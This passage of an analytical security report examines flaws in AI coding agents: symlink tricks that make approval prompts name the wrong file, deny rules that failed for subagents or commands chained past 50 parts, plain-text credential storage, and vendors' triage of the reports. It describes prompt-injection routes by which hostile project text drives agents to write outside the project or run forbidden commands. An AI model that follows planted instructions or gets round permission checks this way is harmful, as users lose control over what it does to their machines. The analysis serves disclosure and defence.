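| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | 6 March | High, 8.5 (probably Amazon) | CVE-2026-12958 | 27 May, language server 1.69.0 | 83 | Fixed |

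Every vendor had at least 125 days before Wiz published, longer than the customary 90. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days just to acknowledge the report. The label "in progress" overstates the responses for Windsurf and Augment, since Cognition had confirmed only that it received the report and Augment had promised an update that never came.

Users of Amazon Q Developer, Cursor and Antigravity can get the fix by updating. Wiz lists no fixed version of Augment or Windsurf. In July, The Hacker News advised against using either on untrusted projects, and that is still sensible for any version without an announced fix. The Hacker News also reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

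Symbolic links have caused security problems since the early days of Unix. Maor Dokhanian, the Wiz researcher who found the flaw, suggested in IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* that vendors racing to release new features sometimes overlook more basic issues.

### Cursor and Amazon

Cursor released version 3.0, which contains the fix, on 2 April, according to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026). Ravia heads Cato AI Labs, another research group that had found the same weakness. Wiz's timeline dates the fix to 5 June, 98 days after the flaw was reported, but that was the day the flaw received its CVE identifier.

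Cato had reported the flaw before Wiz, on 19 February. Cursor rejected it on 23 February because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, one of the ways Cato's hostile text could reach the agent. Cato then wrote directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the case on 26 February. Wiz's report arrived the next day, when the team was already looking at the problem. Cursor might have rejected Wiz's report too if it had arrived a week earlier.

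Cursor didn't confirm to Cato until 1 June that version 3.0 had fixed the linked-file flaw. The public record appeared on 25 June, 84 days after the release. Users who updated promptly were protected, but until then those who delayed had no public warning that the update fixed a critical flaw.

MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes a somewhat different failure from Wiz's. Cursor normally worked out a file's real location before writing, but if that check failed, it relied on the name it had been given and wrote the file without approval. In Wiz's test, the user saw the proposed change under the link's name and clicked Accept. The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato, so one identifier seems to cover both a missing prompt and a misleading one.

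The 9.3 score fits only the case where no prompt appeared. NIST's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* shows that GitHub assigned that score and rated user interaction as none, and that NVD had not yet added its own score. Ravia gives the score as 9.8, which is what the same ratings produce in CVSS 3.1. If the user has to click Accept, version 3.1 gives 8.8, which is High. Cursor's Critical rating is therefore poor evidence of how serious a misleading prompt is.

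Amazon published its AWS bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), on 23 June, 27 days after the fix. The bulletin offers no workaround, but the affected component normally updates itself, so many users already had the fix. CIRCL's *Arbitrary file write in Language Servers for AWS* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that Amazon assigned the identifier itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 8.5 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3. INCIBE published the scores on the same day as the bulletin, so they probably came from Amazon.

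Amazon Q Developer's score of 7.8 fits a local attack that needs user interaction, which matches the bulletin's description of a local user opening a hostile project. GitHub rated the Cursor flaw as a network attack that needs no interaction, which probably explains most of the difference between the two scores. Amazon Q Developer's lower score is odd, because the tool changed the file before the user could object.

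### Asking first or offering to undo

An approval prompt is a gate if the action waits for the user's answer. In Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf, the action didn't wait.

| Product | When the edit happened | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | After approval | A prompt with the link's name |
| Cursor | After approval | The proposed change, under the link's name |
| Google Antigravity | After approval | A prompt with the link's name |
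| Amazon Q Developer | Before any answer | An Undo button |
| Windsurf | Before any answer | Accept and Reject buttons |
| Augment | With no approval at all | No prompt or Undo button |

Windsurf's design is the most misleading of these because "Accept" and "Reject" suggested that the edit hadn't been made yet, when rejecting it only restored the old file. With Amazon's "Undo", users could at least tell that the edit had already been made.

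Undo works well for ordinary project files because the programmer can look at the result, nothing else has used the file yet, and version control keeps the old copy. It also interrupts people less, which matters when they approve nearly everything they are asked about. But it works badly for files that other programs act on immediately. If an edit gives a stranger access to the computer, restoring the file removes that access but doesn't reverse what the stranger did in the meantime.

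Wiz argues that the computer is compromised the moment the agent writes the file, but the attacker may still have to wait to exploit the change. According to The Hacker News, one version of the attack works only if the computer accepts remote logins from somewhere the attacker can reach, and another takes effect only when the user next opens a terminal. A user who clicked Undo within seconds might therefore escape harm, but would have little reason to do so after seeing only a harmless file name.

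A prompt that names the wrong file still offers some protection if it comes before the edit, because a user who reads the proposed text may notice that it doesn't look like a project setting and refuse in time. Windsurf's users could notice this only after the edit, and Augment's users got no prompt at all. The Hacker News therefore goes slightly too far in calling the products that asked first "no safer" because their prompts named the wrong file.

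Augment also read files outside the project through links. In Wiz's test, it displayed the contents of a dummy credentials file in the chat and described them as a key stored in the project. Augment showed no prompt before reading or editing, so both were silent approvals under the definition used here.

A product could combine the two designs by offering undo for edits inside the project and requiring approval for everything else. It would still have to find a file's real location before choosing between them. Wiz recommends resolving every link before showing a prompt, warning the user explicitly if the real file is outside the project, and never writing before the user approves.

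### Anthropic's refusal and the February warning

Anthropic closed Wiz's report as Informative on 15 February, one day after receiving it. Anthropic replied that users must confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts, and that in Wiz's scenario the user had also confirmed a permission prompt. It said the scenario therefore "falls outside our current threat model."

Wiz later found that, by version 2.1.173, Claude Code checked where links led and warned users before writing to sensitive files. Wiz asked whether its report had led to the change, and Anthropic declined to comment. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic said the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, as part of security hardening that followed an internal review. It also said the earlier refusal to comment was an automatic reply from its triage system.

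The explanation for the refusal is believable, so we can't infer Anthropic's views from the earlier "no comment". But it doesn't explain the reply of 15 February. If the product already had a warning, Anthropic would naturally have told Wiz so and asked it to test again. In the part of the reply that Wiz quotes, Anthropic argued only that the user was responsible. The report was closed within a day, so whoever handled it may not have known about the change.

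The date of the warning is harder to confirm. Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42 as the affected version. ClaudeWorld's *Claude Code v2.1.41 Release Notes* (2026), from an unofficial site, dates version 2.1.41 to 13 February, so the version Wiz lists is newer than the one that Anthropic says introduced the warning. ClaudeWorld's *Claude Code v2.1.32 Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention a warning about links, but the summary may be incomplete, and vendors don't announce every security change.

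Several explanations could reconcile these accounts. The February warning may have missed the case Wiz tested. Wiz may have tested an older version but listed the one current when it wrote its report. Or Anthropic may have the date wrong.

An incomplete warning seems the most likely explanation, because similar gaps kept appearing. *SymJack* (2026), by another security company, Adversa AI, reports that prompts for certain shell commands gave no warning about links until version 2.1.129, and describes that version as only a partial fix. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, which concerned the prompt for Claude Code's own file-editing tools, but it suggests that Anthropic was adding such warnings to one kind of prompt at a time.

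Callahan (2026) argues in *GhostApproval* that the February warning undermines Anthropic's defence because it suggests the company recognised the risk internally while dismissing the report. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because vendors often protect users against attacks they don't classify as vulnerabilities. They would have less reason to do so if every extra protection counted as an admission.

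The warning does show that Anthropic could identify the real file and thought users should know about it. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a similar fix on 17 April, for some multi-line commands that had not appeared in full in the session transcript. The release note describes the fix as "closing a UI-spoofing vector." Anthropic evidently considers misleading displays worth fixing for security reasons, however it classifies reports of them.

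### CVE-2026-39861 is a different flaw

Callahan's article also wrongly states that Claude Code received CVE-2026-39861 for the GhostApproval flaw and that Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64. The identifier and the version number belong to another flaw.

According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), CVE-2026-39861 was a sandbox escape. A command inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project. Claude Code's main program, which runs outside the sandbox, could then write through that link without prompting the user. In Wiz's case, the user did see a prompt, but it was misleading.

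The reporter was different too. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861*, an entry in its vulnerability database, credits a HackerOne user called philts. Wiz's GhostApproval post gives no CVE for Claude Code. GitHub published the record on 21 April 2026, two months after Wiz's report was closed. The fix had been available for at least six weeks by then, since version 2.1.69 was out by 5 March.

The sandbox escape scored 7.7 under CVSS 4.0, with the same ratings as several earlier Claude Code flaws. Wiz's database also shows a 10.0 under version 3.1. A 10.0 requires the scorer to assume no user interaction, whereas the 7.7 assumes passive interaction. The 10.0 also requires a change of scope, which is reasonable for a sandbox escape.

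Anthropic accepted this flaw but rejected Wiz's, although both could result in a write outside the project. The main difference is that in Wiz's case the user saw a prompt and clicked yes. The need for a hostile project alone doesn't explain the rejection, because Anthropic accepted another sandbox escape, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), that attackers could reliably exploit only if the user downloaded a malicious project.

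### Did the user consent?

Anthropic argues that the mistake was the user's. Claude Code asked the user to trust the folder and then to approve the edit, and it went ahead only after the user agreed each time.

Wiz and others reply that approval given on false information isn't consent. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty." The user agreed to change a harmless project file, but was never asked whether the agent could change a file that controls access to the computer, and might well have refused.

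Anthropic's argument works only if trusting a folder includes accepting that its contents may be misleading. The practical case for this is much like the case for trusting a project's later changes. Someone who follows a stranger's setup instructions would often run the stranger's installation program too, and that program could do the same damage without a link.

But Claude Code asks users to approve individual edits as well as to trust the folder, so trusting the folder doesn't cover every edit, just as it doesn't cover every MCP server. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation told users they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". They can do that only if the prompt correctly identifies what they are reviewing.

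A developer can also reasonably trust a project because of the name on it and still end up with a hostile folder. The Hacker News describes a worm called Miasma that planted files for AI agents in a Microsoft Azure repository so that hostile code would run when a developer opened the project. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories.

Anthropic must also assume that approval covers whatever the action actually does, or that the user should have found out what it does. A careful user could check every file in a project for links before starting, but an agent is supposed to save people that work, and the program can check faster and more reliably.

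The first assumption in Wiz's argument is that the program can determine the real destination when it writes the prompt. This is well supported, since the operating system can supply the information and Anthropic's later warning uses it.

In Wiz's tests, the reasoning from the model behind Claude Code identified the file as a link to Claude Code's settings, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. "The agent knew," Wiz writes. "The user didn't." That description treats two parts of the product as one. The model produces the reasoning, while the surrounding program creates the prompt and doesn't necessarily use what the model wrote. The reasoning shows that the information was available, but not that anyone designed the prompt to hide it.

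Wiz's post attributes the same sentence, about a shell configuration file, to Claude Code in one place and to Augment in another. The two products may have produced identical wording, or Wiz may have misplaced a quotation. The uncertainty matters little, because the post's separate quotation about Claude Code's settings supports the same point.

Wiz also assumes that users would decide differently if they had the right information. That is less certain, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw, so accurate prompts might prevent fewer attacks than Wiz hopes. But an approval based on wrong information isn't valid, even if the user would have approved an accurate prompt too.

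The hardest question for Wiz's side is how much a prompt must disclose. An edit to a build script may cause harm a week later, and no prompt can list every possible consequence. Adversa AI holds that informed consent requires both an accurate account of the action and enough context to judge whether it is safe. Few prompts would meet the second condition. In the GhostApproval case, Wiz's side needs only a very modest form of the first, because which file is edited is part of the action and the program can state it in one line.

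On that narrower point, Wiz has the better argument. Anthropic can reasonably decide not to pay for such reports, and can hold users responsible for edits that the prompt described correctly. Holding them responsible for an edit to a file that the prompt didn't name is much harder to justify. Claude Code's behaviour also fits the definition of a permission bypass used here, since the write outside the project needed the user's approval, and the user was asked about a different file.

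### Most vendors rejected a similar report

Wiz notes that "the majority of vendors" chose to treat the flaw as a vulnerability and fix it. By its own table, three of the six had done so, which is half. The other count to set beside it comes from Adversa AI, which published a related flaw in May 2026. In that case, the user approved what looked like a routine file copy, and the copy overwrote the agent's own settings. Adversa AI tested products from six companies:

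| Vendor | Response by 27 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejected as out of scope, though the prompt later changed |
| Google | Declined, because the user explicitly approved the command |
| OpenAI | Closed as a false positive, partly for the same reason |
| Cursor | Closed as a duplicate of an existing report about links |
| GitHub | No response yet |
| xAI | No response yet |

Only Cursor treated the underlying problem as a flaw, and it had already received a report of it. Google declined to treat it as a flaw in Gemini CLI or the command-line version of Antigravity, although it had fixed the flaw Wiz found in Antigravity that same month.

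This is partly because the prompts in Wiz's case came from the products' own editing tools, so the vendors chose how to describe the action. In Adversa AI's case, the prompt showed a shell command exactly as written. The text was accurate, but one of the names in it was a link. A vendor could reasonably accept responsibility for its own descriptions but decline to interpret every shell command.

The distinction is hard to justify to a user, who in both cases reads one file name and changes another file. Anthropic eventually made Claude Code's shell prompts more informative as well. Adversa AI concludes that Anthropic rejected its report "on paper" but fixed the problem in practice. It doesn't establish that the report caused the change, and Anthropic was already working on a broad fix for bypasses of the command prompt in early May.

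The source of the rule Anthropic applied is also unclear. According to Adversa AI, HackerOne triage staff cited an exclusion for links used to get around permission prompts, but the bounty policy Anthropic published on 7 May contains no such exclusion. The exclusion may have been in an earlier version or a separate list, but a researcher who read only the 7 May policy would have expected the report to be in scope.

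### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the limit on where Claude Code can write. An earlier version of its security page said writes were "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary". Under that description, a write that left the project through a link was plainly a failure, even if the user had approved it.

Anthropic promises less on the current page. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the project. Anthropic explains that this limit "is a permission prompt", so a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

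This is a fairer description of the product, and it would support Anthropic's position on Adversa AI's report. It offers less support for Anthropic's position on Wiz's report, because the accuracy of a permission prompt matters more if that prompt is the only thing keeping the file tools inside the project.

Many users will no longer see the prompt, because auto mode lets most edits inside the project go ahead without review. A clearer prompt does not protect those sessions. They are protected only if Claude Code resolves where a link leads before deciding whether an edit is inside the project.

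## Reports filed in Claude Code's public issue tracker

Security companies such as Wiz and Mindgard reported their findings to vendors privately, but ordinary users are more likely to report a failed rule on Claude Code's public GitHub issue tracker, as they do other faults. In 2025 and 2026, users reported on the tracker that deny rules failed to cover some commands and tools, and that Claude Code was saving passwords in a settings file. Anthropic fixed some of these faults. A bot closed the first report about the passwords, and ten months later the problem made the news.

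### How an issue differs from a security report

Issues are public, and anyone with a free GitHub account can open one. The reporter describes the fault, and others can add comments and evidence. Labels sort issues by type, such as bug or feature request, and by product area, but they don't include a severity score.

GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one series, so the growth in those numbers shows roughly how busy a tracker is. Claude Code's numbering had reached 11,226 in November 2025 and passed 91,000 by early November 2026. About 80,000 entries were added in that year, or more than 200 a day, which is more than most teams could read closely.

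Anthropic uses bots to keep up with the issues. One compares each new issue with earlier ones and can close it as a duplicate if nobody objects within a few days. Another closes issues that have been inactive for a long time. A person or bot closing an issue can give the reason as "not planned", which GitHub uses for faults that the maintainers won't fix or can't reproduce and for reports that have gone stale. The label may therefore mean that an engineer decided against a fix, or that nobody looked at the report. On HackerOne, by contrast, even "Informative" is supposed to mean that the vendor read the report.

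In the repository's security policy, Anthropic asks people to report vulnerabilities on HackerOne rather than in the issue tracker. But a user whose deny rule fails during ordinary work may consider the failure a bug, especially if no attacker was involved, and never look at the policy.

GitHub lets projects accept vulnerability reports privately, as draft security advisories that only the researcher and the maintainers can see until publication. Cursor accepted reports this way in 2025. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne but publishes its advisories in the same repository as the issues. An advisory has set fields for the affected versions, the fixed version, the severity and the CVE, so security software can read it and warn anyone who still runs an old version. An issue is mostly free text, and few companies would get an automatic alert when someone files one about a deny rule that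 didn't work.

Filing in public still has advantages. Users learn about a flaw before it is fixed and can protect themselves, for example by turning on the sandbox. People with the same problem can find one another and compare versions and settings, whereas private reporters usually don't know whether anyone else has reported it. It is also clearer how to get a CVE for a public flaw if the vendor refuses to assign one, although someone has to request it.

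Attackers can also read reports filed in the public issue tracker, and there is no guarantee that anyone at the vendor will take charge of a report or judge how serious it is. The reporter may also lose a reward, since opening a public issue first presumably breaks the confidentiality rule in Anthropic's bounty policy.

### Deny rules that left gaps

Many of the permission issues concern deny rules that worked in one part of Claude Code but not in another. Some involve subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts to do part of a task. Others involve MCP tools, which come from outside programs, or several shell commands joined into one. theorydelta's *Claude Code deny rules do not enforce across MCP tools* (2026), from a field guide to AI tools, gives the outcomes of nine issues as of late April:

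| Issue | Reported fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5465 | Subagents did not follow deny rules | Not planned |
| 6699, August 2025 | Deny rules did not work in general | Closed |
| 8961, October 2025 | Claude Code ignored some deny rules in local settings | Still open |
| 25000 | Subagents ran shell commands despite a deny rule | Duplicate |
| 26923 | Hooks failed to block shell commands and subagents | Fixed |
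| 27040, February 2026 | Claude Code read and edited a denied file with no prompt | Stale |
| 28008 | Searches could reveal what was in a denied folder | Not planned |
| 28595 | An MCP tool could read a denied file | Duplicate |
| 28784 | An allow rule for one command also approved a command joined to it | Fixed |

theorydelta picked these issues to illustrate a weakness, so two fixes out of nine is not a fair measure of how Anthropic handles its tracker. The fixes do show that a public report can work. Issue 28784 was a serious one, because a user who had allowed a harmless command could find that a destructive command had run along with it. That is much the same harm as in CVE-2026-24887, which came in through HackerOne and got an advisory with a High score. theorydelta mentions no advisory or score for issue 28784, only that a later release fixed it.

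The "not planned" outcomes are harder to interpret because the label alone doesn't establish why an issue was closed. theorydelta takes the closure of issue 5465 as confirmation that Anthropic regards the subagent problem as a limit of the design, and it may be right. But a bot closed issue 5544, the first report about saved passwords, as "not planned" for inactivity. That issue was filed shortly after 5465, which could have been closed the same way.

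Closing duplicates can also leave the tracker with no open entry for a fault that several people have reported. It makes sense to close a new report in favour of an older one that is still open, but a bot may later close the older one as stale. theorydelta counts at least five separate issues about subagents and deny rules. It gives outcomes for two of them, and both are closed.

Not all nine reports describe a permission bypass. The University of Vermont tells its staff that file tools and shell commands reach files by separate paths, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. By that reasoning, issue 28595 describes a gap between what users expect and what the rule covers, since the user could also have denied the MCP tool. Issue 28008 is a mixed case because it covers both shell searches and one of Claude Code's built-in search tools, which Anthropic's best-effort promise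 did include.

The subagent reports are the strongest candidates for permission bypass flaws. Issue 25000 lists at least 22 shell commands that subagents ran without approval in a session where a deny rule covered the shell. Anthropic tells users that deny rules hold in every permission mode, so they should also apply to subagents, which are part of Claude Code. If the report is accurate, Claude Code silently approved commands that the deny rule should have blocked.

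Anthropic later did some of what issue 28008 had asked for, even though the issue had been marked "not planned". By version 2.1.259, released around the start of September 2026, Claude Code prompted the user when a shell search might read a denied file, according to Aident AI's *Claude Code Keeps Prompting for Read(.env)*. Users then reported prompts for searches that covered only other file types and so could not have read the denied file. Aident AI, which sells software for agents, advises users to narrow the search and keep the deny rule, but some will probably delete the rule to stop the prompts.

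theorydelta concludes that nobody should treat deny rules as a security boundary, and recommends testing them after every update. The testing is good advice, since users reported failures of ordinary file rules in August, October and February. But the three reports describe different symptoms, so they don't prove that one fault kept coming back. theorydelta also accepts that the rules do block Claude Code's main file tools in interactive sessions, which is the situation that most users have in mind when they write one.

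### One report through both channels

In March 2026, John, the human operator of an AI agent named Rowan, reported a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules to the public tracker and HackerOne at the same time. *The Receipt Was Lying* (Rowan, 2026) describes a deny rule against a Git command that discards files. Claude Code often joins several commands into one, and the rule did not apply when the forbidden command came later in the chain.

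John opened issue 36637 and proposed a fix with 34 automated tests. The private report went to the unpaid programme that Anthropic ran at the time, which closed the report as Informative. Anthropic replied that deny rules are "not designed as a security barrier against adversarial command construction" and are meant to constrain the agent's well-intentioned actions. Anyone who needs a hard boundary should enforce it with the operating system or a sandbox.

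The reply's recommendation of a sandbox is sound, but the rest of it doesn't fit the report, which involved no adversary. Claude Code had joined the commands, as it usually does, and the user had forbidden one of them. If deny rules are meant to restrain an agent that isn't malicious, this one failed at its purpose. According to theorydelta, Anthropic's documentation also described command rules as "aware of shell operators", the symbols that join commands, so a user who had read it had good reason to expect the rule to work.

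John blamed automated triage. The report had used a notorious deletion command as shorthand for the worst that could happen, and John believes a language model gave too much weight to that example and treated the whole report as a matter for the operating system. In a Hacker News post the next day, *First-token-only flaw in Claude Code permissions (triage bot too)* (Apylon777, 2026), the reporter asked for a human to read the report. A copy of the post shows three points and no comments.

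There is no direct evidence that a model made the decision, and a hurried person could have misread the report in the same way. The automatic "no comment" that Wiz received shows that automation plays some part in Anthropic's triage, but that reply contained no assessment of a flaw.

Rowan's technical case has weak points too. The passing tests show that the proposed fix works as intended, but not that Claude Code had the fault. Rowan also cites issue 31523, filed two weeks earlier, as independent support. Judging by the part SynapseAI copied, that issue was a complaint about how many prompts and saved rules combined commands produced. Ignoring everything after the first command would, if anything, have reduced the number of prompts.

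### The limit on very long commands

Nine days after Rowan's account, a second report about combined commands got far more attention. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, describes a limit on how many subcommands Claude Code would check against the deny rules. If a command contained more than 50, Claude Code stopped enforcing the rules and asked the user for approval instead. Researchers found the limit in leaked Claude Code source code, according to Salmon's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026).

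Anthropic set the limit deliberately because checking every part of a complicated command had made the interface freeze, according to an internal ticket reported by Cyber Security News. The engineers reasoned that people rarely join so many commands by hand, and that a prompt would be enough when they did. But a language model can write a command of any length, and hostile text in a project could include instructions to write a long one.

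John's account is hard to reconcile with Rowan's. If Claude Code checked up to 50 subcommands one by one, a deny rule should have caught a forbidden command near the start of a short chain. The two reports may concern different versions of Claude Code, or John may have found a real failure and misjudged its cause.

A user working at the keyboard still saw a prompt, so Adversa AI's headline overstates the bypass by calling it silent. In effect, a deny rule had become an ask rule, which is still a permission bypass because the user had asked for a block. The prompt was also a poor substitute for a block, since few people would read a command with more than 50 parts to the end. Sessions that approve actions automatically might show no prompt.

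Cyber Security News reports that the same code already contained a newer parser (the component that splits a command into its parts) that applied deny rules correctly to commands of any length. Public versions still used the old one. In Salmon's article of 9 April, a security executive complained that the fix still existed only inside Anthropic. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic has since released a fix and that the flaw affects only older builds.

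Press coverage may partly explain why a fix came within days when issues in the tracker had gone months without one, but a fix that engineers have already written is also much quicker to release than one that nobody has started.

### Passwords saved with "don't ask again"

The other large group of issues concerns passwords and access keys that the permission feature saves in plain text. When a user gives a shell command standing approval, Claude Code stores an allow rule in the project's local settings file. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, including any password or access key in it. Those credentials are exposed if the file later becomes public. This flaw isn't a permission bypass, because the user approved the command before it ran.

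A user reported this as issue 5544 on 11 August 2025. A bot closed it as "not planned" on 3 January 2026, after 60 days without activity, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), which draws on The Hacker News. Users filed three more reports, none of which got a reply from Anthropic. Automatic processes closed at least three of the four reports.

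Two of the later reports were probably filed in late 2025, judging by their issue numbers, while issue 5544 was still open. A comment on issue 5544 would have counted as activity and might have kept it open, but a separate report of the same fault did not count. The bot's measure of activity was therefore a poor guide to whether the fault still existed.

People kept finding the problem after the bot closed the issue. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, posted three weeks later, describes a user who was tidying a settings file and found 37 saved commands containing credentials, six of which needed replacing immediately. In February, the writer of the security site ironPeak described finding his own database passwords and keys in a project's public history. He released a free tool that searches for such files, which helps companies find their own leaks but could also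 help thieves find them.

In April, the security company Lakera searched for the file in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of 428 copies held live credentials. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains how the saved rules come to contain keys. By April, a public bug report had existed for eight months.

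### Apiiro's count

Apiiro, another security company, published a much larger study on 5 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, 1,122 of which held at least one secret. iTnews reports that Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's current models and concluded that it came from Claude Code itself rather than the model. Apiiro shared the research with Anthropic before publication.

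Later in the month, Pplware's *Claude Code está a expor passwords e chaves secretas no GitHub* reported a still larger count by GitGuardian, a company that specialises in finding leaked credentials. The searches covered different ground:

| Search | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | npm packages | 33 of 428 files held credentials |
| Apiiro | Current files on public GitHub | 1,122 of 104,185 files held 1,379 different secrets |
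| Apiiro, wider search | Also older versions, shared settings and saved chats | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |
| GitGuardian | Tens of thousands of projects | Over 31,000 secrets, at least 5,000 still valid |

Apiiro's main search found secrets in about 1% of files, and Lakera's found them in nearly 8%. Part of the difference may be because Lakera's sample was small and GitHub blocks many recognisable keys before they reach a public project. GitGuardian's total is about twelve times the total from Apiiro's wider search, probably because GitGuardian counted more kinds of file or more of their history.

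Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, although one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key had been live. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, and others gave access to servers, cloud accounts and code hosting. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. The researchers also found the owner password for a medical-records database.

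In half of the affected repositories, the file had been there for at least 217 days. In the other half, it therefore appeared no earlier than about the beginning of April 2026, nearly eight months after the first issue. If Anthropic had acted on that issue within six months, it could have prevented many of the leaks Apiiro found.

Deleting the file doesn't undo the leak, because Git keeps old versions and other people may have copied the project. Apiiro advises owners to replace every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up. The file carries some risk even if it never leaves the computer. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud searched its victims' machines for stored secrets, and this file would have been easy to find.

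### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands, since there are good tools for that, but that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He then made three points, which Slashdot quotes in full.

Cherny's first point was that the file is meant to stay on the user's computer. Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file when creating it, so Cherny concluded that in these cases people had created the files by hand and added them to their projects. This is probably wrong for many of the files, because according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes the file the first time a user gives a standing approval. The instruction to ignore it goes into that user's personal Git settings, not into the project, so, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*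 explains, the instruction doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine or a file that Git already tracks.

Apiiro also found that 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced had a commit to the file that listed Claude as a co-author. Apiiro infers that Claude often added the file itself. Some of those users may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder, but even then they hadn't created the file by hand.

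GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* says that Claude Code should have listed the file in the project's own ignore file, which is included in every copy of the project. This small change would prevent many accidental leaks. Anthropic may have avoided it because the whole team shares the ignore file, and colleagues might not welcome an edit they hadn't asked for. An agent that is already editing the project could ask before changing the ignore file.

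"Permission rules are old hat," Cherny wrote next, and he advised everyone to use auto mode. Auto mode produces fewer standing approvals and therefore fewer saved commands, but it leaves existing files unchanged. A reader pointed out that it can also still prompt the user about a sensitive command, which the user might then approve permanently. Cherny answered "good catch". His advice also fits poorly with Anthropic's recommendation of deny rules for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

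Cherny lastly said that every developer should have software that scans for secrets, which is sensible but would have caught only some of these. According to iTnews, the popular scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog flagged 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files, respectively. Together they missed 215, or 19%. Such tools recognise the typical format of a key, but a password that someone made up and typed into a command can look like any other word. Apiiro didn't report a figure for GitHub's own scanner, which Cherny recommended.

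### What a fix would involve

Anthropic plans to try making auto mode detect secrets in commands and building basic scanning into Claude Code. Neither change seems to have reached users by the end of November. On November 30, *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) still described Claude Code as saving approved commands together with their credentials.

An exact rule is safer than a pattern because it allows only one command, but it also saves any password in that command to a file. Apiiro advises users to approve patterns instead, which keeps the password out of the file but lets the agent run every command that fits the pattern. Claude Code could store only a fingerprint of the approved command, but then users couldn't read their rules to see what they had allowed. The cleanest solution is Apiiro's other suggestion, to keep the secret outside the command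 and refer to it by name. Claude Code could encourage this by refusing to save a standing approval for any command that appears to contain a password. It would miss some passwords, as the scanners do, but the only inconvenience to users would be getting asked again.

The flaw has no CVE or severity score in any of these accounts. It would be hard to score because the harm depends on what the user typed and where the file went, and the attacker only has to read a public web page. But the CVE Program doesn't require an attack on the software itself, and storing passwords in plain text is a recognised type of weakness. If someone had filed issue 5544 on HackerOne, Anthropic would at least have had to decide whether the flaw was a vulnerability.

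### The trackers of Codex and Gemini CLI

Codex and Gemini CLI have public issue trackers on GitHub as well, and OpenAI and Google also use language models to sort new issues. Both companies ask people to report vulnerabilities privately instead. Gemini CLI's labels include a priority, which is based on how soon Google plans to address an issue, not on how dangerous it is.

A more important difference is that Codex and Gemini CLI are open source. Someone who reports a faulty permission check can point to the lines responsible, and others can confirm the diagnosis or see when a fix goes in. OpenAI's February 2026 change to unenforceable read limits was visible this way, although it had no advisory. Claude Code's repository holds the issues and some add-ons but not the main program. As an outsider, John couldn't correct the rule checker itself, so his proposed fix had to be a hook that checked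 commands separately. Without the main program's source, readers of issue 36637 couldn't determine whether he had the cause right.

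## Google's changing classifications for Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Google twice changed how it classified reports on its coding agents in 2025. It raised a flaw in Gemini CLI, its terminal agent, from the lowest severity level to the second highest. It closed a report on Antigravity, its code editor, as intended behaviour and then reopened it the same day. In early 2026 Google fixed a bypass of Antigravity's strictest mode and paid for the report, although it had listed command execution through prompt injection as a known issue that earned no reward.

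### Gemini CLI's jump in severity

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and the security company Tracebit reported a flaw in it two days later. Users could approve a command for the rest of a session, but Gemini CLI could treat a harmful command as the approved one and run it without further approval. The display could also hide the harmful part. An attacker could exploit both faults by planting text in a project, even with the default settings, once the user had approved a harmless command.

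Google rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity on the day it arrived. On 23 July it changed the ratings to P1 and S1 and escalated the report to the product team. Both scales start at 0, the highest rating, so the new ratings were each one level below the top. Google released the fix in version 0.1.14 on 25 July, and Tracebit published its account on 28 July, the agreed date.

Google took 26 days to raise the rating and only two more to release a fix, so the low first rating may have left users exposed for several extra weeks. Tracebit doesn't explain why Google raised the rating. Several other people found the command-matching fault independently during that month, which would have made it more urgent. The first reviewer may also have seen the report as ordinary prompt injection and given too little weight to the faulty check.

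In a comment to Tracebit, Google described its security model as "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing" and said that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, and the warning included nothing about the approval check being unreliable. Google still fixed the check. In July 2026, *Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI и Antigravity* (Antipov, 2026) reported ways around the sandboxes of all four products.

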